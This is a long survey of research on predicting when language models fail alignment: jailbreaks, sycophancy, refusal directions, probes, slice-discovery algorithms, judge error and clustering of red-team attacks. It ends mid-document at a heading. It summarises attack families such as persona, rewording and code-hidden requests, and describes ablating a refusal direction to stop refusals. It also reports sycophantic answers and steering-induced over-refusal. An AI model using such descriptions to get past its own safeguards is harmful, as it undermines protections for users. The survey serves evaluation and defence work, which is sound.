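# Finding the conditions that predict jailbreaks, sycophancy and other alignment failures

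## What it means for an alignment failure to be predictable

After a language model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further to help users, refuse dangerous requests and be honest. The trained model may still grant a dangerous request that it refuses in another wording, or praise a user's bad business plan even though it corrects the same user's arithmetic. Responses that go against the purpose of the training are called alignment failures. To predict which inputs cause them, researchers search for groups of prompts with high error rates, sort records of past attacks, test single features of wording, and train classifiers on the numbers a model computes internally.

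Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts and it fails on 200 of them, or 2%. Of those prompts, 300 have something in common, and the model fails on 120 of them, or 40%. It fails on 80 of the other 9,700, or about 0.8%. The overall failure rate doesn't show that 3% of the prompts produce 60% of the failures.

Real conversations show the same pattern. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, sorted them by topic, and used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, roughly the habit of telling people what they want to hear. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

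Anthropic had topic labels to sort by. Often there are none, and the property that matters is a latent condition: a property of the input or of the model's internal state, not labelled in advance, under which a given failure is more likely. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model fails more often than elsewhere. Write F = 1 when the model fails on a prompt and S = 1 when the prompt belongs to the slice. The condition is then

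P(F = 1 | S = 1) > P(F = 1 | S = 0) + ε

where ε is a margin that the researcher chooses. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a study of image and medical classifiers, state the same inequality in terms of performance and set the margin at 10 points of accuracy.

The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. The 200 failed prompts have a failure rate of 100%, against 0% for the rest, but grouping them this way is useless because nobody can tell whether the next prompt belongs to the group. The definition therefore requires a describable property. To predict failures, someone must also be able to check for the property before the model answers.

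### Counting jailbreaks and sycophancy

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In practice, researchers use the term for a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. They collect such prompts by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

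Sycophancy is defined more loosely. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the most popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who define it as a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. This leaves out many cases. For example, someone who asks whether to go back to a former partner may hold no belief that could be fact-checked, but can still get a flattering answer. A wider definition that covers such cases is agreeing with, praising or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

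The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which answers are harmful. The rate also depends on the number of attempts per prompt, because models sample their answers with some randomness. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as successful if at least one of ten sampled answers is harmful. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, that rule would give a success rate of about 40%.

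### What a predictor can use

The simplest predictors are attributes that anyone can find in the text, such as its topic, its length, and whether the request is a command or a question. Measuring them doesn't require access to the model, but someone has to think of them first.

Embeddings relax that requirement. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and an algorithm can then look for regions where failures are dense. A person still has to work out afterwards what the prompts in a region have in common.

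The remaining option is to look inside the model that fails. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers it computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and researchers have to choose which to use. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) use those at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started its response.

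A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input or of the model's behaviour. The simplest version in Kirch and colleagues' work is logistic regression:

ŷ = sigmoid(w · x + w₀)

Here x is the activation. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant w₀, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and w · x measures how far the activation lies along it. The same researchers also train small neural networks as probes, in case no single direction captures the property.

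Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders are trained without labeled examples. An encoder converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero entry. Each direction is a sparse autoencoder feature, and many features match a concept that a person can name. For instance, Klerings and colleagues work with a feature in Google's Gemma-2 2B whose label describes imperative verb forms. Another language model usually generates these labels after training, and some features match no nameable concept.

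One direction has a literature of its own. In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that most changed refusals when removed or added. In 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing this refusal direction from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

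A refusal direction is any direction along which a larger value makes refusal more likely. A model has several, so the claim that refusal depends on a single direction now looks too strong. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of the 11 still raised refusals on harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the kinds of refusal unrelated to safety.

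Probes and directions produce scores, which researchers usually grade by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose three failures (positive cases) score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless cases (negative cases) score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. AUC ignores how common failures are, which matters a great deal when they are rare.

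### Harmful input, refusal and attack success

A predictor may target whether the input is harmful, whether the model will refuse, or whether the attack will succeed. Researchers easily conflate these targets because they coincide on plain prompts, where models refuse most openly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues subtract mean activations on harmless instructions from mean activations on harmful ones, which mixes harm with refusal because the two sets of instructions differ in both.

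During a jailbreak, a model's internal signals of harm and refusal can diverge. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the formatting token that follows it, using three families of attack that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal. Attacks that reworded the request lowered the harm signal and left the refusal signal high. Attacks that hid the request in code lowered both, leaving them close to those of innocent prompts. A harm detector at the instruction's last token would therefore have caught only the persona attacks, and a refusal predictor would have wrongly predicted that the model would refuse the reworded requests. Once the model was writing its answer, the harm signal came back strongly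 in the persona and rewording attacks but weakly in the code attacks.

Joad and colleagues designed their test set to account for the overlap between harmful prompts and refused prompts. It has 50 prompts from each of four pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, and benign and answered. A harm detector and a refusal detector give opposite results on the harmful prompts that were answered and the benign prompts that were refused, so those two pools can be used to distinguish them.

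An attack may fail even when the model answers a harmful request. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) cites earlier work on "empty" jailbreaks, where the model does not refuse but supplies little of substance. Klerings and colleagues found a similar gap when they suppressed the imperative feature in Gemma-2 2B. The model stopped refusing 23% of the harmful commands it had previously refused, but only 8% drew harmful content.

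The meaning of a good score also depends on what is being predicted. Kirch and colleagues built their 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests. A perfect detector of harmful requests would give every attempt the same score, so its AUC for predicting success would be 0.5.

### Prediction and causation

A probe with a high AUC shows that the activations carry information about an outcome, but not that the model uses that information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a variable can be easy to decode from activations and have no causal connection to the output. A probe for such a variable can still serve as an alarm as long as the correlation holds, but changing the variable would not repair the model.

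An intervention tests the causal claim by keeping the prompt fixed, adding some multiple of a direction to the activations, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Klerings and colleagues amplified the imperative feature on harmful requests that were not phrased as commands and that the model had answered. The model then refused all of them. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strengths, led it to refuse 18% on average, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, and an intervention without such a baseline is hard to interpret.

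Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes it. They compared a whole family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how widely activations spread within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain mean difference. A small λ corrects for the spread, which helps detection: the probe can put weight on a number unrelated to the concept simply because doing so cancels noise. Adding that number to an activation has no reason to move the concept. Across three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with side effects on neutral text held equal, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The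 concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result carries over to refusal only by analogy.

If 11 different directions inside a model can all induce refusal, inducing it with one of them does not show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction. Researchers can also intervene on the text, even when they cannot see a model's internals. Klerings and colleagues rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms while keeping the meaning, so a difference in attack success between the forms suggests that grammar affects the outcome.

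### Judge error

Nearly all of these numbers depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Gao compared a widely used judge, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark of harmful requests, with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. The two agreed on 90.1% of them. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

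At those error rates, the slice of the 10,000 prompts would appear to fail about 49% of the time and everything else about 17%. A contrast of nearly fifty to one would shrink to three to one, and most of the apparent failures outside the slice would be the judge's errors. This probably overstates the problem for everyday traffic, since Gao's sample is full of attack outputs, which are harder to judge than plain refusals, but it may understate the problem for attack outputs. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, then tested other judges on a balanced selection. On some of these responses, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

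Random labeling errors make a predictor's target noisier, but systematic errors can lead it to predict something else. When Gao added one sentence of refusal before harmful responses and left the rest unchanged, three general-purpose chat models acting as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their previously correct verdicts. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn to predict whether the model opens with an apology. The choice of judge can also reverse how models rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge (40% against 24%) but less often under a ChatGPT judge (36% against 64%).

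Sycophancy labels carry the same risk. Anthropic's classifier checked for willingness to push back, hold a position under challenge, give proportionate praise and speak frankly. Frankness is harder to judge in a conversation about faith than in one about a pay rise, so some of the gap between 38% and 9% could come from the classifier. Comparing its labels with human labels for each topic would show how much.

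## How slice discovery algorithms find groups of high-error inputs

A slice discovery algorithm starts with a set of inputs and a record of which ones the model got wrong, without being told which properties of the inputs matter. Most of these algorithms turn each input into an embedding, group inputs that lie close together and share a pattern of errors, and attach a description to each group. Someone still has to collect new inputs that fit the description and check whether the model fails on those too. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, found that the researchers who introduced these methods mostly skipped this check.

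Slice discovery methods come mainly from work on images. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so training images of collapsed lungs often show a drain too, and some classifiers came to rely on it. They missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain. Hospital records may not say which patients had no drain, in which case a developer could not have sorted the errors that way.

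### Domino's mixture model

Ordinary clustering groups inputs by similarity, without taking the model's errors into account. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer was, to each embedding before clustering still often missed the slices. This is probably because one extra number has little effect on the clusters when the embedding already contains hundreds.

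Their algorithm, Domino, makes errors part of what defines a group. It assumes that each input i, with embedding zᵢ, true label yᵢ and model prediction ŷᵢ, came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own size, its own location and spread in embedding space, and its own frequencies of labels and predictions. Domino chooses these to maximize

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

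Here P(Sⱼ) is the share of inputs in group j, and P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a bell curve that is highest at the group's centre. The last two terms favour groups whose members share a true label and receive the same prediction, such as a group of mostly missed diagnoses. The inner sum runs over all groups because we don't know which group an input came from. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each input's chance of belonging to each group and recomputing the groups from those estimates. Domino fits 25 groups and returns the ones in which labels and predictions differ most.

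The exponent γ sets how much errors count relative to similarity. Suppose a prompt on which the model failed lies equally close to two groups, with failure rates of 40% and 2%. If failure is the only outcome in the formula, γ = 1 makes the first group 20 times as likely as the second. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Differences in similarity can also produce very large factors, because even a compressed embedding contributes 128 numbers to the product. They advise lowering γ when the groups make no sense and raising it when the model doesn't underperform on them.

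To describe a group of images, Domino uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same embedding space. Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. The subtraction keeps Domino from describing every group of bird photos as "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on slices they had planted. They built 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a trained model that did worse on a known slice. Depending on the setting, the slice was rare in the training data, the label was correlated with something irrelevant, or the training labels in the slice were unusually noisy. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. In about 35% of settings, the first phrase Domino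 returned was the exact name of the slice.

The best method of 2022 missed nearly two thirds of the slices planted in the benchmark. Its true performance could be somewhat better, because the benchmark gives no credit for finding real weaknesses that nobody planted. But discovery reportedly gets harder as the planted effect gets weaker.

Domino did best on rare and noisy slices. In photographs, an average of 64% of the ten most typical members of its best-matching group belonged to the planted slice, about twice the figure for the next-best method. On correlation slices, however, Domino did worse than simply sorting the results by true label and prediction, without embeddings. A developer who tests refusals can do the same sorting by hand, separating harmful prompts that the model answered from harmless ones that it refused.

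The choice of embedding also mattered. On photographs, CLIP embeddings beat the classifier's own final-layer activations by nearly 15 points on the same top-ten measure. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a correlated feature, such as chest drains, has to represent it somewhere.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, do without groups. For each class, they take images that the model did not train on, record which ones it classified correctly, and train a linear support vector machine on the CLIP embeddings to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. This kind of classifier looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between two sets of points. The vector w perpendicular to the boundary gives the failure direction, and each image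 x receives a score

s(x) = w · x + b

where b is a constant and the most negative scores mark the images that most resemble the model's mistakes.

Jain and colleagues tested this on a model that sorts faces into old and young, trained on data with too many old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset, but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. It picked out these two groups more consistently than Domino. To describe a direction, they take a specific caption such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", subtract the embedding of a generic one such as "a photo of a person", and score the difference with the same classifier. In a second test, they made one type of object rare within each of 20 categories, for example beavers among aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption naming the rare type as the hardest in 80% of the categories.

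Unlike Domino, the method also checks whether the errors have a simple pattern in the embedding. If the support vector machine does no better than guessing on held-out inputs, there is no such pattern, and little point in trying to name one. In the faces experiment, the support vector machine's held-out accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation the researchers had planted.

However, the method finds only one direction per class. If invented emergencies and requests in rare languages both jailbroke a chat model, one direction would have to combine the two, whereas a mixture model could separate them. Otherwise the method is easy to apply to language models, with prompt embeddings replacing image embeddings and a judge's verdicts replacing right and wrong answers. If the inputs are the language model's own activations, the result is a linear probe.

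### Grouping errors by influence, neighbours or concepts

Later methods define similarity between errors differently. One approach compares the errors' causes in the training data. The influence of a training example on a prediction is roughly how much the model's loss on that prediction would change if the example had less or more weight in training. Wang and colleagues (2023, cited in Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*) group inputs whose predictions depend on the same training examples. This can help a developer find the data that needs fixing, but it requires access to the training set, which outside testers of a commercial chat model don't have.

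Yu and colleagues themselves link each input to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and look for a tightly connected patch with high loss. Their reasoning is that real data tend to lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space, so a chain of neighbours tracks similarity better than straight-line distance. Each input i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm chooses the weights to

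maximize Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

where lᵢ is the loss on input i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, and α caps the slice at a fraction of the n inputs. The first sum favours inputs that the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours inputs that are neighbours. On 886 settings from the Domino benchmark, the share of the top ten members that belonged to the planted slice was 61% for rare slices, against 53% for Domino, and 47% against 36% for correlation slices. Yu and colleagues also compare the methods on compactness, but their own algorithm maximizes compactness, so the precision figures are better evidence.

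Yu and colleagues ran one test on text, using a small language model they had trained to detect toxic comments. The model recognized 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% of those in the slice that their new algorithm found. In the slice that Domino found, it recognized 56%. To find out what the comments in the new algorithm's slice had in common, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten of them and ten from the whole toxic category, then read the comments themselves. They concluded that the model tends to miss toxic comments that speak very favourably of minority groups. The slice may well be real, but ten comments is a small sample for describing it.

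Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that captions from a second model such as CLIP do not reliably explain why the first model failed. They use a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Their algorithm changes one concept at a time to see which ones cause the errors, clusters the failed inputs by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts its inputs share.

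In a well-known test that involves telling land birds from water birds, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background does not fully explain its errors. Background is the usual explanation because most training photos of water birds show water. One error slice consisted of land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized in the dataset are water birds. A caption that mentioned only the lake would have missed the size error. In tests on four datasets with known slices, CB-SLICE matched or beat Domino and the other methods on all of them. But it needs a model with a concept bottleneck and labels for the concepts, and its explanations cannot include a condition missing from the concept list.

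### When a judge decides what counts as an error

Refusals and flattery usually can't be checked against correct labels the way an image classifier's outputs can. Partly because it is often unclear when generated text is "incorrect", *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares language models, looking for kinds of text on which one outperforms another.

These methods need little mathematical change to work on alignment failures. If every prompt in a test is harmful, the true label is always "refuse", so one of Domino's two outcome terms drops out and the other becomes the probability of the judge's verdict. If the test also includes harmless prompts, y records whether the model should refuse and ŷ records whether it did, so Domino can group dangerous answers separately from needless refusals. Sycophancy often comes in degrees, which the neighbour method can handle because it accepts any loss, such as a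 judge's score from 0 to 10.

Errors in the labels are a bigger problem. A slice discovery algorithm looks for groups of inputs with many recorded failures, so it will find the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's. If most of a judge's false alarms came from crime fiction, the algorithm would report crime fiction as a weakness of the model, and the group would look coherent and have a high failure rate. The model's randomness also adds noise to the labels. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten will usually look safe in a single trial, so it would help to sample several answers per prompt and use the share that fail.

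Research on text has mostly avoided these difficulties by studying classification. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. The method trains a classifier to recognize a slice from a few examples whose membership is known, then asks a person whether the comments the classifier is least certain about belong to the slice. The classifier's inputs are activations from Llama-3.1-8B or sparse autoencoder features computed from them.

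Zhang and colleagues report competitive accuracy with 2 to 10% of the slice labels. On the "disagree" slice, for example, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels, and a support vector machine on autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000. The support vector machine did better on slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, than on slices defined by readers' reactions, probably because comments about the same identity share more vocabulary.

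These accuracies are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of comments that belong to the slice. If 80% of the comments lay outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. The person answering the questions also already knows what the slice is, so the method is more useful to a developer who has noticed, say, three flattering answers about startup plans and wants to find the rest with little effort than to one who has not noticed any failures yet.

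No published study appears to run an algorithm like Domino on refusal or sycophancy. The closest work skips part of the procedure by clustering only the failures. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate computers and sometimes do damage after an innocent instruction. It uses language models to sort the instructions that led to harm into clusters and list the recurring phrases in each. Researchers also use this approach on successful jailbreaks. It can't show that a phrase raises the failure rate, because the phrase might be just as common in instructions that caused no harm.

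*SyPS* (2026) instead fixes the conditions for testing sycophancy in advance. It presents the same question in a neutral form, with a confident opening, with a hedged opening, and with a plea for validation. This gives a clean comparison, but only between framings the researchers had thought of.

### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders provide many candidate conditions without researchers having to specify them in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that autoencoders are more promising for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline, than for working with known ones. When a researcher already knows the concept, simpler tools do as well or better. In one study the paper cites, covering 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not outperform classifiers trained on the model's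 ordinary activations.

In this method, a researcher trains an autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and asks a language model to describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more clicks. The researcher can then have the texts labelled directly for the concept and test the correlation again without the autoencoder. This check matters because a feature can activate on only some of the texts that contain its concept, or its description can be misleading.

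For alignment failures, the outcome would be the judge's verdict. In a fairly close application, which Peng and colleagues cite, researchers used the recipe to find which properties of a chatbot's response predict that human raters will prefer it. Toxic responses had high win rates in some of the data, which is worth knowing before training a model on those preferences.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions in a model's training data by searching for pairs of features that have unrelated descriptions but occur together more often than chance would predict. In the data used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model, they found that maths prompts in a special format co-occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the response, and the trained model had learned to use the phrase with such prompts. This habit is harmless,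 but the same search could in principle find prompts that trigger flattery.

The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, but they found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire, the company that made it, had removed many harmful features, which someone studying jailbreaks might need.

Some failures may also have no feature in common. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares 147 cases in which a small model declined to answer with 402 in which it gave a wrong answer. Among 32,768 features, one stood out for refusals. It produces the opening token of the refusal and accounts for the causal effect. No feature stood out in this way for the wrong answers, and the strongest ones concerned topic, phrasing and the format of the attempt. If wrong answers have many unrelated causes, a search for a single condition will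 return whatever topics were hard in that set of questions.

*FailSAE* (2026), designed for models that process both images and text, trains an autoencoder and a failure predictor in turn, then adjusts both together to make the features better at separating different kinds of error. Because the features are shaped by one set of failures, they need to be tested on another.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

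Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices lead people to true beliefs about a model. They ran Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs, and took 20 slices from each. For comparison, they made 20 more groups by sampling the model's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, without knowing how each had been made, and wrote down what kind of photograph the model seemed to have trouble with. This produced 180 hypotheses, three per group.

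To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched for photographs that matched its wording and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object. They could not find at least 15 matching photographs for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, which left 136. Of these, 73% of the hypotheses for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

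Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the beliefs students formed using it were wrong. Looking through random mistakes gave a correct answer about a third of the time. Three students saw each Domino or PlaneSpot slice, and all three wrote equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the slices. For 30%, they wrote three different descriptions.

The coherence of a slice had almost no relation to whether the student's description of it was correct. The students marked how many of the 20 photographs on display fitted their description, and the rank correlation between this number and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all the Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

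Johnson and colleagues think this follows from how the algorithms work. Suppose a detector misses 30% of broccoli everywhere, including in dim kitchens. An algorithm that looks for similar inputs with errors can collect only the images of dim kitchens where the detector missed the broccoli. The resulting slice is coherent and has a 100% error rate, even though the detector does no worse in dim kitchens than elsewhere. A slice of a chat model's flattering answers about poetry could easily be misleading in the same way.

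### Slices that appear by chance

Even groups formed without looking at the errors can mislead if there are enough of them. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts regardless of their content, and a researcher forms 1,000 random groups of 50. The average group contains 2.5 failures. The chance that a particular group contains 7 or more, a failure rate of at least 14%, is

P(X ≥ 7) = Σₖ₌₇⁵⁰ C(50, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012

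where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 50. About 12 of the 1,000 groups will therefore show nearly three times the true failure rate or more, and the worst will usually show 16 or 18%. A language model asked what the 50 prompts have in common will probably come up with something.

Feature searches have the same problem on a larger scale. If none of 32,768 features had any relation to an outcome, about 330 would still pass a test at the 1% significance level. The problem is even worse for slice discovery algorithms, because they choose groups partly by their errors. With Domino's γ at 10, a group's failure rate in the data used to find it is almost useless as evidence.

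One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups and an overall level of 5%, each group has to pass at 0.005%. In the example, a group would need at least 11 failures out of 50, or 22%. The correction removes nearly all of the chance findings, but also most of the real ones. A group with a true failure rate of 14% would pass only about 8% of the time. The correction also requires knowing how many groups the search considered, which is hard to determine for an algorithm that adjusts its groups continuously.

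A researcher gets more reliable results by using the first dataset to shortlist groups, then testing each one on new prompts. If each group gets 200 new prompts and needs at least 20 failures to pass, a group with a true failure rate of 5% passes about 0.3% of the time, so the 12 chance findings will almost certainly all drop out. A group with a true rate of 14% passes about 96% of the time. A small validation set can often discard a group whose failure rate really is high. With only 50 new prompts and a bar of 7 failures, the 14% group would pass just 56% of the time.

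For the check to work, the researcher has to set the description and the threshold for success before seeing the new results, and choose the new prompts without knowing which ones fail. The user study may have fallen short of this. By the paper's definitions, the matching photographs came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so some of the errors that suggested a hypothesis may also have counted as evidence for it. If so, even Domino's 73% is slightly too high.

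Testing a slice on a held-out half of the dataset guards against patterns that arose by chance, but the slice's description can still be wrong. Collections of jailbreaks often contain many copies of one template with different requests inserted. If a role-play template works, a slice described as "role-play" will have a high failure rate in both halves, although the cause may be a single sentence in the template. Testing the model on role-play prompts written by people who have never seen the template would show whether the description holds.

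## Clustering the successful attacks in red-team data

Researchers have rarely applied slice discovery algorithms to refusals, but red teams have been sorting their own results since at least 2022. After a red-teaming exercise, a developer has thousands of attack prompts, each judged a success or failure, and can group them by meaning to see where the model is weak.

### Early maps of attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's chat models to say something bad. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged a model's activations over each conversation and applied UMAP, an algorithm that reduces long vectors to two dimensions while keeping similar ones near each other. They coloured each point by success and labelled the visible clusters by hand. Requests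 for advice on violence seemed to work more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. Smaller clusters included attacks about animal abuse and 916 attempts to obtain personal information.

The colours are only a rough guide. The workers attacked 12 models that differed in size and safety measures, and one model received 46% of the attacks, so a bright region may just contain more attacks on a weak model. Raters also disagreed about what counted as success. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, or 0.49 for a yes-or-no judgement.

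Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the crowdworkers with a language model, which wrote 500,000 questions for a DeepMind chatbot. A classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive. The researchers represented each of the 18,444 questions behind those replies by the average of its word embeddings, then grouped the questions into 100 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, such as if it were invisible. The chatbot tended to accept the premise, so the researchers suggested giving it more examples of a speaker rejecting one.

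Ganguli and colleagues mapped every attack, including those that failed, while Perez and colleagues clustered only the successes and left out about 481,500 questions that drew harmless replies.

### Effort and vulnerability

Leaving out the failed attempts makes it impossible to tell a weak spot from a popular one. Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attacks about drugs, of which 100 succeed, and 50 attacks about forged references, of which 30 succeed. Drugs account for 77% of the successes, but the model fails on 5% of the drug prompts and 60% of the forgery prompts. In general, for a cluster C,

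P(C | F = 1) = P(F = 1 | C) · P(C) / P(F = 1)

where F = 1 means that the attack succeeded and P(C) is the share of all attempts that belong to the cluster. A cluster of successes shows the left-hand side. The developer wants P(F = 1 | C), the failure rate, and can't get it without knowing how often the attackers tried.

About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, an average of more than 600 each. Anthropic paid most of the workers per set of five conversations, and some saved time by using a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. A worker can fill in such a template hundreds of times, and the results will form a dense cluster whether or not the model is unusually weak against that kind of attack.

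Automated attackers can be even more repetitive. Perez and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the target model gave an offensive reply. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Clustering its successful questions would mostly show what the attacker had learned to repeat.

Clustering cannot reveal weaknesses that the red-teamers never tested. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in their crowdworkers' data that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The data also lacked role-play attacks, in which the model plays a malevolent character, though the researchers had found such attacks in informal tests.

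The missing denominator is easier to supply if the red team kept its failed attempts. Perez and colleagues could have assigned each of the 481,500 harmless cases to its nearest k-means centre and computed the model's failure rate for each of the 100 clusters. They did something close to this for phrases, reporting, for example, that 46% of replies containing "invisibility" were offensive.

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, sorted opening messages from Anthropic's data into four clusters, keeping every prompt, and averaged the toxicity of each model's replies. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did worst on prompts about insults and emotional harm (0.164) and best on privacy (0.057). Llama-2-7B did worst on privacy (0.354). Both models received the same prompts, so the attackers' effort can't explain the difference. But the scores came from a tool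 that detects toxic language, so a polite explanation of how to burgle a house could get a low toxicity score. The researchers also describe an evaluation set of only 100 prompts, or about 25 per cluster.

### Four ways to combine meaning and harm

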